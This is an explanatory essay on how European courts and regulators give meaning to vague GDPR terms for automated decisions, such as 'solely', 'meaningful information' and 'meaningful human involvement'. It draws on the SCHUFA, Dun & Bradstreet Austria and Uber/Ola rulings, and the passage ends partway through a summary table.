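# How courts interpret vague AI terms such as meaningful human review, explanation and fairness

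## How vague words in a statute get a meaning

When a computer helps to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a public benefit, the laws that govern the decision rely heavily on general words. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic behind such decisions, and requires "fair" processing of personal data. It defines none of those words, so courts and regulators have had to develop tests for what they mean.

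A mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment had rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It took a regulator, a city authority and three courts to work out what that phrase required the agency to tell her, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

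### Core and penumbra

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate as having open texture if there could be some object for which neither the established use of the word nor any other fact settles whether the word applies. Waismann's first example was an animal that looks, feels and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. English speakers have never had to decide whether such an animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, so their use of "cat" doesn't settle the question. Waismann thought that even "gold" had open texture. Chemists could define it by its spectrum, but a substance might still turn up that passed every chemical test for gold and gave off a new sort of radiation.

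Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because speakers apply them inconsistently, and more accurate rules can fix that. Rules can't remove open texture in advance, because nobody knows what doubt will arise next. Once an unexpected case arises, the doubt is fairly easy to resolve. Speakers can decide the case one way, as Shapiro and Roberts note, or let the word take on two uses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Courts mostly take the first option because they have to give judgment.

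Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann did not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. This distinction matters in court because a judge may know everything a bank clerk did with a credit score and still be unsure whether the bank decided "solely" by machine. A better definition would help that judge, but it would not help one who has a clear test and no record of what the clerk did.

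In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes share some features with a car and lack others. Hart called the settled cases the core of the word and the debatable ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, he argued, deduction cannot settle whether the word applies, so someone must take responsibility for deciding.

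Better drafting would shrink the penumbra but not remove it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aim is partly undecided. The people who banned cars from the park chose quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. A judge therefore has no hidden intention to discover, and somebody has to make that choice for the first time when the child arrives. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt, but they also use general words and need interpreting themselves.

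Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, attacked the idea of a settled core. Schauer (2008) recounts his counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, yet few people would think that the rule against vehicles forbids the memorial. If they are right, a rule's purpose matters even where its wording looks plain. According to Schauer, Fuller mistook Hart's almost offhand remarks about clear cases for a theory that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core. Even so, the example is a useful warning that plain wording may not settle a case in a court that routinely consults purpose, as the Court of Justice does.

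### Ambiguity and contested concepts

Ambiguity is a simpler problem than vagueness. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, and the reader has to choose between them or accept them all. For example, the Court of Justice of the European Union observed that "meaningful", like the German *aussagekräftig*, can mean that information is easy to understand or that it has a certain value. A court can resolve the ambiguity by ruling that both senses count, but it will still have to decide whether a letter to a customer is intelligible enough when some parts are clear and others obscure.

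Other words are harder to settle because people disagree about what they should apply to. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) noted that people who dispute whether a picture is painted in oils agree on what "painted in oils" means, but people who dispute whether it is a work of art may agree on every fact and still disagree about what counts as art. For a concept to be contested in this second way, it must appraise an achievement; the achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently without absurdity; and its form must be able to change unpredictably. Each side must also know that others use the word differently and defend its own use against theirs. Evidence and argument can sustain such a dispute but never end it. Gallie compared it to a championship without points or judges, in which supporters of the fastest bowlers and supporters of the straightest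 each call their own team the champions.

Gallie's examples of contested concepts were art, democracy and the Christian tradition, and "fair" seems to meet his conditions as well. Calling a lending decision fair expresses approval, which might rest on accuracy, equal treatment of different groups or the chance to correct a mistake, and people rank these differently. "Solely" does not meet the conditions, because calling a decision solely automated is not praise, and all parties can start from the same clear case of a machine refusing an online loan application with no person involved. A court fills a gap when it defines either word, but in defining "fair" it also takes a side, and the losers may have respectable reasons to keep arguing. Gallie noted that a person's proper use of a contested concept today does not reliably predict how that person will use it next.

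### Rules and standards

Legislatures have some control over how much they leave open. They can write a rule, such as a speed limit, which settles what the law requires before anyone acts, or a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", which leaves a judge to settle it afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone must investigate and decide in advance what to require. Standards typically cost more to use, because anyone planning to act must work out what the standard requires, and a court judging the act must work it out again.

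The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends partly on how often people will apply the law. Suppose a rule costs *R* to create and *r* per application, and a standard costs *S* and *s*. After *n* applications, the rule is cheaper if *R + nr* is less than *S + ns*, that is, if *n* exceeds *(R − S)/(s − r)*. If a precise rule costs €2 million more to write and saves €100 per application, it recovers the extra cost after 20,000 applications. Lenders score millions of people, so on this arithmetic alone credit scoring seems suited to rules. Hart's point about ignorance favours a standard, since a detailed rule written in 2016 would have described the scoring systems of that year and might not fit later ones.

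Kaplow added that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. He also separated the choice between a rule and a standard from the choice of how detailed the law should be. A rule can be simple or detailed, and so can a judge's reasoning in applying a standard.

Hart observed in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that when courts treat their decisions as precedents, they make a vague standard more specific over time, much as a rule-making agency would. Some legislatures deliberately leave this work to an agency. They require a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, but delay penalties until the agency has defined those words for a given industry. When courts do the work instead, the first litigants bear much of the burden. After an Austrian court ruled in her favour, CK waited more than five years for the EU Court of Justice to rule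 on what her right included.

### The provisions of the GDPR

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. The data subject is the person the data is about. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates someone, for example by predicting their economic situation or behaviour. The numbered recitals before the articles give the legislators' reasons and guide the interpretation of the articles, but they impose no duties on their own.

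Fairness appears near the start, in Article 5, *Principles relating to processing of personal data*. The provisions on automated decisions come later and refer to one another.

| Provision | Content | Words left open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Controllers must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently in relation to the data subject | "fairly" |
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | The controller must disclose, without waiting for a request, the existence of automated decision-making under Article 22, the logic involved, and the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 13 covers data collected from that person, Article 14 data from elsewhere | "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
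| Article 15(1)(h) | The data subject can obtain the same information by asking for it | the same phrase |
| Article 22(1) | A person has a right to be spared any decision that rests solely on automated processing (profiling counts as such processing) if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way | "decision", "solely", "similarly significantly" |
| Article 22(2) | The right falls away if the decision is necessary for a contract with the controller, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents | "necessary", "suitable measures" |
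| Article 22(3) | In the contract and consent cases the controller must provide safeguards, which must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and challenge the outcome | "human intervention" |
| Recital 71 | Safeguards should include specific information, human intervention, a chance to express a view, an explanation of the decision and a chance to challenge it | "explanation" |

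Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) lists three conditions in Article 22(1): there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The duty to disclose the logic applies "at least in those cases". So the word "solely" limits both the rights in Article 22 and the right to learn the logic, and a firm that keeps its decisions outside Article 22 may also escape the duty to explain them. As the table shows, Recital 71 mentions an explanation but Article 22(3) does not, which left room to argue over whether the GDPR grants a right to one.

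Recital 71 uses "human intervention" in two senses. It first describes recruiting "without any human intervention", meaning that nobody took part in making the decision. It later lists a right to obtain human intervention, meaning that a person reconsiders a decision the machine has already made. Using "human involvement" for the first sense and "human intervention" only for the second would be clearer.

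Enough human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, so the right to human intervention under Article 22(3) does not arise. Suppose two banks both truthfully advertise "human review". At the first, a loan officer properly weighs each application, including the score, before refusing it, so the refusals are not solely automated. At the second, software refuses applicants by itself, and staff reopen the file when someone complains. These refusals are solely automated decisions, so the bank needs a ground for them under Article 22(2). Reopening the file supplies one of the safeguards in Article 22(3).

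The GDPR's wording may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states' governments had agreed a position on simplifying the EU's data protection rules. The proposal, known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and other laws. White (2026) reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it was heading into trilogues, the negotiations between the Council, the European Parliament and the European Commission.

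### Who decides what the words mean

Guidance from regulators is usually the first source of meaning for a vague word. Each member state has a data protection authority, which investigates breaches of the GDPR and imposes fines, and these authorities issue guidelines together. Their advisory group at the time, the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Such guidelines do not bind courts or create duties for companies, but firms can get a fair idea from them of how regulators will act, and judges can borrow from them. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union cited the 2018 text to support its own reading.

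A regulator's decision binds the company it addresses, which can challenge it in court under Article 78 of the GDPR. Other companies can learn from the decision but do not have to obey it. After CK complained to the Austrian authority, for example, it ordered the agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to disclose meaningful information about the logic of her assessment.

The agency did so, citing trade secrecy. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had not given CK the information, or at least had not adequately explained why it could not. That judgment became final and bound the parties. CK then asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the agency comply. The city refused, saying the agency had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the judgment. The order to provide "meaningful" information had left the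 next official to decide what "meaningful" meant. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine exactly what the agency had to hand over.

The Vienna court then made a preliminary reference. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a national court to suspend a case and ask the Court of Justice what an EU law means. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must generally ask, unless the answer is already clear. The parties, the European Commission and the member states' governments can submit arguments, and in CK's case Spain, the Netherlands and Poland did. An Advocate General, a member of the Court who advises the judges, may deliver an opinion, which the judges are free to reject.

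The Vienna court sent its questions in 2022. The Court of Justice put them on hold while it dealt with SCHUFA, a German case on whether a credit score is itself a decision, and answered them in February 2025.

The Court of Justice interprets the law, then returns the case to the national court to decide. The Vienna judges must apply that interpretation to the facts, but it sometimes leaves them discretion. On one point, the Court said only that they "could" find a certain kind of explanation sufficient. Courts and regulators in the other member states must interpret the provision the same way, though any national court may refer a further question. A preliminary ruling therefore has the widest reach of any step in the process, and only new legislation or a later ruling by the Court can displace it.

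The Court of Justice of the European Union considers a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the law. The wording includes every official language version. The French, Dutch and Portuguese versions of "meaningful" lean towards usefulness, the Romanian towards relevance, and the Spanish and Polish towards importance. The judges treated these senses as complementary rather than choosing among them. For context, they looked to neighbouring provisions, including Article 12, which requires information to be concise and intelligible. For purpose, they found that the information is mainly meant to enable a person to use the rights in Article 22(3) to express a view on the decision and contest it. In CK's case, all three considerations supported the same reading. The Court's formula does not rank them for cases where they conflict, so a lawyer who predicts from the wording alone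 may be wrong when, as with Fuller's truck, the purpose supports a different reading.

### Three questions for a usable test

A ruling of this sort replaces the statute's words with other words. The new words are an improvement if they have operational meaning, which means they provide a test that an outsider can apply to obtainable evidence to predict how a court will decide a new case. Readers can judge whether they do by asking three questions.

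Two Austrian authorities disagreed about whether the agency had told CK enough. The Federal Administrative Court held that it had not, while the City of Vienna, considering the same order and the same disclosures, held that it had.

A precise test is of little use to a person who cannot get the evidence it depends on. According to the Vienna court, the information CK received showed very good credit standing, but the profiling actually used had led to her rejection. She could not find out why because the agency held the formula and claimed secrecy. In other cases, the evidence may exist only in the memory of an employee who handled hundreds of applications that week.

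Even when judges agree on how to apply a vague term, a designer may not be able to tell in advance what to build. An engineer finishing a lending system needs to know now what the system should record, what it should show to staff and what the refusal letter must contain. Several judges might hear a loan officer testify and all conclude that her review was genuine, without saying anything the engineer could use to design a screen or a log file.

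A test could also do well on all three questions and still be bad. Suppose courts held that any click by an employee takes a decision outside Article 22. They would agree with one another, the logs would prove the click, and a designer could add the button in an afternoon. Hart described the drawback of such certainty in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*: it settles future cases in advance, "but also in the dark". If an employee clicked through a customer's file without reading it, the customer would have no right to human intervention, and perhaps none to an explanation.

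## When a computed score counts as a decision

CK's case had to wait for the SCHUFA case, which arose after a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. The bank asked SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, how likely she was to repay. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA returned a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed that as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused her the loan, although SCHUFA had no negative payment entries on file for her.

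SCHUFA produces such a score by assigning a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that she will behave as the group has. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice in October 2021.

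The Wiesbaden judges asked whether an agency makes a solely automated decision when it computes a score and a lender then "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice answered yes on 7 December 2023, in its first ruling on Article 22 of the GDPR. *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, by Noguera, notes that a bank employee had made the final decision on the loan. Before the ruling, companies had generally understood that Article 22 did not apply if a person took the last step.

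### The three conditions

The Court examined the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn, starting with "decision", which the GDPR does not define. The judges reasoned that a decision need not change anyone's legal position, because the article also covers acts that affect someone significantly in other ways. Recital 71 supported this reading, since it provides that a decision "may include a measure" and lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges concluded that "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

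The CJEU dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, as Advocate General Pikamäe had already concluded in the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-634/21* (2023), and the Wiesbaden court had described the scoring as automated in its question. If the score is the decision, only human involvement in producing it matters, so the TeamBank employee's later involvement did not count. A careful loan officer may keep a bank's own refusal outside Article 22, but the agency's score could still fall within it if she relies on it heavily enough.

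The judges assessed the score's effects by looking at the bank's behaviour rather than at what losing a €5,000 loan does to a person. They took from the referred question that the bank drew strongly on the score, and from the Wiesbaden court's findings that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. From this they inferred that the score affected the applicant "at the very least" significantly. Genicot remarked on Verfassungsblog that the Court seemed to have swapped two of its conditions. Whether the score determines the outcome for the applicant is more naturally a question about where the decision lies, but the Court answered it as a question about effects.

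### Why the Court read the article broadly

If the judges had held that only the bank makes the decision, OQ could not have demanded the logic behind her score from SCHUFA. She might have asked the bank, if its refusal was itself solely automated, but a bank generally does not know how the agency computed the score and so could not have explained it. The judges called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that firms would get around Article 22.

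This is a good argument for placing the duty on the agency. But it doesn't show how heavily a lender must rely on the score before the duty arises, because SCHUFA holds the formula whether banks follow its scores nearly always or half the time. It also applies only weakly to a bank that computes its own scores and can explain them. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, suggest there may be room to treat cases without such a gap differently.

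The Court also held that Article 22(1), which gives people a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, is a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person invokes it. The judges relied on Article 22(2) and Recital 71, which together allow such decisions only on the grounds of contract, law or explicit consent, and on the article's purpose of protecting people from the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination. Under the prohibition, the agency needs a ground before it scores anyone in this way. The wording could also have meant that a firm may carry on until somebody objects, which would not protect an applicant who does not know that a computer scored her.

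SCHUFA's best candidate for a legal basis was Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which regulates how firms use scores. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it could authorise an agency to produce them. The Court of Justice left that question to Wiesbaden, but said SCHUFA would automatically be in breach without a valid legal basis. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth held that Paragraph 31 did not provide one (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). It also rejected contractual necessity, because SCHUFA had no contract with the woman suing it. Boardman and Lölfing think a firm could still argue that the decision is necessary for the contract between lender and borrower. German lawmakers have meanwhile worked on a new scoring provision.

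### How strongly is "strongly"?

The phrase "draws strongly" comes from the Wiesbaden judges' question, and the Court repeated it almost word for word in its answer. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court wrote that the score plays a "determining role", which sounds stricter in English. The language of the case was German, and the German text, quoted at length in a ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), uses the same word, *maßgeblich*, in both places. Its meaning ranges from "significant" to "decisive". The German lawyer Helbing translates the condition as "depends decisively" in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*.

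So the Court of Justice replaced one vague term with another. Whether a score is a "decision" now depends on whether a lender draws strongly on it. The closest thing to a threshold is the finding about "almost all cases", but that finding described the lending in the Wiesbaden case, and the Court of Justice did not make it a minimum.

Three lenders might buy the same score and use it differently. Of every 100 applicants with a low score, the first lender refuses 98, the second 80 and the third 55. The judgment covers the first, at least on its face, since 98 in 100 is "almost all cases". It leaves the second open, because 80 in 100 is less than "almost all", but a score that leads to so many refusals might well play a determining role. The third is the least likely to be covered, because nearly half of its low-scoring applicants get loans, but nothing in the judgment excludes it.

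A refusal rate can also mislead. People with low scores often have low incomes or heavy debts, and a lender may refuse them for those reasons. Suppose the first lender gave its staff the same 100 applications with the scores blacked out, and they still refused 95. The score then changed the outcome for three people. If the third lender's staff did the same and refused only 10, all of them among the original 55, the score accounted for the other 45 refusals. On these figures, the third lender relies on the score far more than the first, although it has the lowest refusal rate and the first has the highest.

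The Wiesbaden court seems to have had something like this comparison in mind. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, it observed that a deficient score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan, even where the investment otherwise appeared worthwhile. That comparison is much better evidence of reliance on the score than a refusal rate, but the Court of Justice repeated only the point about refusals. Only the lender could run the comparison with the score blacked out, because an applicant sees one refusal and the scoring agency may never learn what the lender decided.

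### What the agency can know

Genicot's main criticism starts from that last difficulty. Whether a score is a decision now depends on what the buyer does with it, so the same number could be a decision at one bank and only information at another. Yet the agency must comply with Articles 13 and 14 before it processes the data, so in Genicot's view it must know in advance how the score will be used. An agency can hardly foresee every use, since landlords, employers and insurers use credit scores too.

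Boardman and Lölfing call the factual premise of the judgment "questionable" because, in their experience, agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider factors other than the score. They also expect the judgment to be difficult to apply.

Part of the answer lies in the purpose of the protection, because excusing an agency that didn't know how lenders used its scores would leave applicants in the gap that the Court wanted to close. Contract terms are also weak evidence of what lenders do. In Bayreuth, SCHUFA argued that it had contractually barred its customers from processing the score automatically, but it offered no evidence of how they did decide, and it lost on the point. The Bayreuth court added that SCHUFA could easily have asked them about the refusals in dispute. TeamBank's score came from a scorecard made specially for its EasyCredit loans, so SCHUFA must have known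 something about how the score was used.

None of this helps an agency that sells a standard score to thousands of firms and wants to know now which of its duties apply. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. This would be simple to apply, but the US duty is only to disclose. Article 22 also prohibits decisions that lack a legal ground, so treating every score as a decision would extend the ban to scores that nobody relied on.

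### What national courts did with the test

The case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled for OQ on 19 November 2025. TeamBank confirmed that it requested the SCHUFA score for every application and used it at several stages, but argued that the score was one factor among many, alongside income and existing debts. PPC Land reports that the court found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient even if other factors also affected the outcome. TeamBank had a special scorecard because standard scores did not predict defaults on these loans well enough, and the court reasoned that such a scorecard must carry substantial weight. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the court required the commissioner to act against SCHUFA but did not specify how.

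In 2021 the same court stressed how often a low score led to refusal. By 2025 it gave weight to the effort the bank had made to obtain a better score. That effort is easier to prove, but it is only evidence about the bank's general process, because a lender can value a score highly and still refuse a particular applicant for another reason.

Other courts have used different evidence again. The table draws on PayTechLaw's survey of German rulings, the Bayreuth judgment and a later Austrian one.

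| Court | What it required |
|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, May 2024 | An abstract risk that the score would have a determining influence |
| Bamberg Regional Court, March 2025 | Commercial use of the score, together with letters from banks; the score need not be the only reason for refusal |
| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | A specific refusal, after which the lender's paid use of the score raises a rebuttable presumption of decisive influence |
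| Higher Regional Courts in Munich and Nuremberg, February and June 2025 | Specific, substantiated proof that the score determined the individual decision |
| Austrian Supreme Administrative Court, June 2026 | Findings of a concrete decision, of the score's decisive influence on it, and of its effect on the person |

These differences can change the result. In Bayreuth, a low-scoring applicant for a small consumer loan could start with a presumption in her favour, even against the lender that refuses 55 in 100. In Munich, an applicant to the lender that refuses 98 in 100 would still have to show that the score determined her own refusal.

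The higher courts point out that German credit rules require lenders to consider income, collateral and assets, so nobody should presume that the score decides. The Bayreuth judges thought it would be highly unusual for anyone to check a refusal individually after a bad score in largely automated mass business, but accepted that lenders probably treat the score as one criterion among several for more significant loans. Both descriptions may be accurate for different products, which suggests that the size and type of loan are a better guide to the score's role than general assumptions about banks. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four SCHUFA cases back to Dresden, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026) reports that the test is still decisive reliance on the score.

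Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) applied the same test outside credit, in a dispute over a program that estimated jobseekers' chances on the labour market. The public employment service both ran the program and used its results, so no separate agency held the formula, and the gap in legal protection that had worried the Court of Justice did not arise. The Austrian court nonetheless held that profiling is itself a decision when it decisively guides a later one.

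Courts later limited when a score counts as a decision. A man had asked a credit agency to explain a score that a mail-order company had requested in 2019, when such companies could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments after a bad report. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the score, and the lower court upheld the order because the agency's customers paid for the score and it was a decisive factor in what they did next. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling because nobody had established that the company made any particular decision about the man, and the mere possibility of one was not enough.

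The Austrian and Bayreuth courts differ less on this point than they appear to. The Bayreuth judges also required a refused deal, went through the list of enquiries with the claimant one by one, and excluded those where SCHUFA had sent no score. They wrote that SCHUFA may calculate scores as it pleases until a score reaches a customer and significantly affects a decision. The two courts may differ on whether a lender's willingness to pay for scores helps to prove that a score caused a refusal. Kellner and Legath's *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (2025) reported a further preliminary reference on credit scoring and Article 22, so the Court of Justice may yet settle some of this.

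### Similarly significant effects

The Court of Justice inferred that the score significantly affected the person from the fact that the bank relied on it. This confuses how much the score influenced the outcome with how much the outcome matters to the person, and one can be large when the other is small. If a shoe shop makes every low-scoring customer pay by card, it relies on the score completely, but those customers can still buy shoes. A mortgage lender may give the score only modest weight, even though its refusal prevents a family from buying a house.

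In OQ's case the significant effect was easy to establish, because Recital 71 already names the refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Bayreuth court readily accepted that refusals of consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 also qualified. It followed the Court of Justice in inferring a significant effect from the score's decisive influence on the loan decisions. It considered the claimant's distress separately, when it awarded her €3,000 in damages. She had told the judges that she felt like an outcast, unable to get credit, overdraw her account or buy in instalments.

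The Verwaltungsgerichtshof separates the two matters more clearly. A court must find that the score decisively influenced a decision and that the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The lower court had made neither finding in the mail-order case, so the judges did not decide whether losing the option to pay by invoice is significant enough.

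## When human involvement counts as meaningful

In the SCHUFA case, the bank employee's involvement in refusing OQ's loan made no difference, because the score itself was the decision. But many companies compute a score and act on it themselves, so their employees' involvement can take the decision outside Article 22. These companies have good reason to show that somebody checked the software's result, and courts must decide how much checking is enough.

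Some of the most detailed rulings on meaningful human involvement come from cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Their software allocates rides, checks for fraud and can lock a driver out of the app. A group of drivers, most of them from the UK, took both companies to court in Amsterdam.

### The guidelines of 2017–18

The standard of "meaningful human involvement" comes from the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, which its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed. Article 22 does not contain the phrase. Under the guidelines, a person's part in the decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, and should consider all the relevant data.

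The guidelines also give an example, which Zwenneblog (2022) quotes in Dutch. A decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in making the final decision, but it is if employees rubber-stamp the software's output.

A company can prove an employee's authority with a system permission that lets her reinstate a driver, and her competence with training records. Proving that she considered the relevant data is harder, since a log may show that she opened a file but not that she thought about it. The term "token gesture" describes a review that fails these criteria and does not add another test.

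The example about "other factors" is also unclear in some cases. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking a detour, and an employee who knows the city sees from the same GPS trace that he was avoiding a level crossing that is often shut. She clears him without opening any new file. Her local knowledge changed the result, but a court could doubt whether it was another factor or just a better reading of the same data. There is also no minimum time per file, so a trained reviewer with full authority who spends 20 seconds on each driver is a borderline case.

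### Dismissals for suspected fraud

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, and told them they had broken its terms by committing fraud. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them, and asked for information about its logic.

Uber replied that its software only raised a signal. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the company said a specialised team investigated each signal, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that this was meaningful human intervention and refused the drivers' request.

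The court had not tested that account. The drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, as Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments*. They still considered the case clear-cut because a whole team took the decisions. That view was reasonable on the facts the court had accepted.

A few weeks earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result in a separate case and ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers. It ruled by default because Uber had not appeared. In ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), an Uber spokesperson called that ruling "automatic and not considered", while the drivers' lawyer said bailiffs had served the summons at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. The winning side's account of the dismissals went unchallenged in both cases,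 so neither ruling is much use for predicting how a court would judge a review that both sides had argued about.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that human involvement in the dismissals of Uber drivers was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found three of the four drivers' dismissals solely automated. WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists the opposite outcome, which matches the 2021 judgment, but Fountain Court Chambers confirm that the appeal overturned that judgment's finding on human review.

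The judges relied on several facts. In its own privacy statement, Uber told users that it made automated decisions to deactivate people identified as having engaged in fraud. Its notices to the drivers were very general and mentioned no specific conduct. The team worked in Kraków, Poland, and nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. According to the trade news site TaxiPoint, the court also found that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. WageIndicator adds that Uber gave no examples or numbers of drivers it had contacted after temporarily blocking them.

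The fourth driver lost. His notice had named the conduct that Uber objected to, and the court refused his request for information.

### How good was the evidence?

The lack of information about the reviewers' qualifications matches the guidelines most closely, since a court cannot judge whether reviewers are competent without knowing anything about them. A company can also supply this information easily. The privacy statement is good evidence too, because Uber wrote it before the dispute and had no reason to understate its employees' role. But the statement described a general practice, and companies sometimes word such statements broadly to be safe.

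The notices are weaker evidence. A careful investigator might send a vague letter to avoid teaching fraudsters how the company catches them, and a program can insert "you cancelled nine rides in one hour" into a template without anyone reading the file. If courts keep treating a specific notice as a sign of human work, companies can generate specific notices automatically, and the notices will no longer help show that a person was involved. This reasoning has already produced an awkward result, because the fourth driver learned the most about the accusation but had no right to learn the logic behind it.

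The team's location in Kraków is weak evidence by itself, because a reviewer can read a file as carefully there as in London. The distance matters mainly because it is consistent with the team having had no contact with the drivers.

Hearing the driver is one of the safeguards in Article 22(3), not one of the guideline criteria. The court counted the lack of a hearing against Uber, and so used part of the test for human intervention to help decide whether there had been human involvement. This is sensible, because a reviewer who never asks the driver may not have all the relevant data. Uber gave the example of "cancellation fraud", which its software may suspect when a driver repeatedly cancels rides within a short time. The driver may have cancelled because his car kept stalling, and only he can tell the reviewer that.

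The 2021 and 2023 judges reached different results largely because the later court expected Uber to support its description of the team. They did not openly disagree about what "meaningful" requires. The rulings show why a company that wants to keep its decisions outside Article 22 should record who reviewed each file, what training they had, what they looked at and why they agreed with the software. It is unclear whether those records would be enough. For example, if two trained employees wrote a page of reasons for every dismissal but never contacted the driver, the 2023 reasoning could support either result.

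### Deductions, fraud scores and ride allocation

In the disputes over the companies' other systems, human work hardly featured. The parties argued mainly about whether the results affected drivers significantly.

Ola deducted money from a driver's earnings when its system classified a ride as invalid. The system imposed the penalty itself, and Gellert and colleagues' account of the District Court's reasoning mentions no employee who checked it. In March 2021 the court held that the deductions were automated decisions with a significant effect, because they changed the driver's rights under the contract with Ola. On that reasoning even a €5 deduction might qualify, since the court relied on the change in contractual rights rather than the amount.

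The court ordered Ola to disclose the main assessment criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could understand the deductions and check whether they were correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues knew of no court in Europe that had previously recognised a right to this kind of explanation.

The drivers did less well on Ola's other systems, which included a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the software that allocated rides. The District Court accepted that the systems had some influence on drivers' behaviour but found no proof of a significant effect. It reached a similar conclusion about Uber's software for matching drivers with passengers. Ola still had to give drivers access to anonymised passenger ratings and the information it used to create the profile and the fraud score, according to Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or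 data to drivers*. The drivers could therefore see what information went into the score, but not how Ola combined it.

In April 2023 the Court of Appeal took a much broader view, counting ride allocation, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud probability scores as automated decisions, along with the dismissals. There is a good case for including ride allocation, because the software allocates every ride and so affects a driver's whole income, even though the driver loses little when a single passenger goes to someone else.

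| Process | Human work the company described | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's dismissals for fraud | A specialised team, two of whose members had to agree | Outside Article 22 | Solely automated for three of four drivers |
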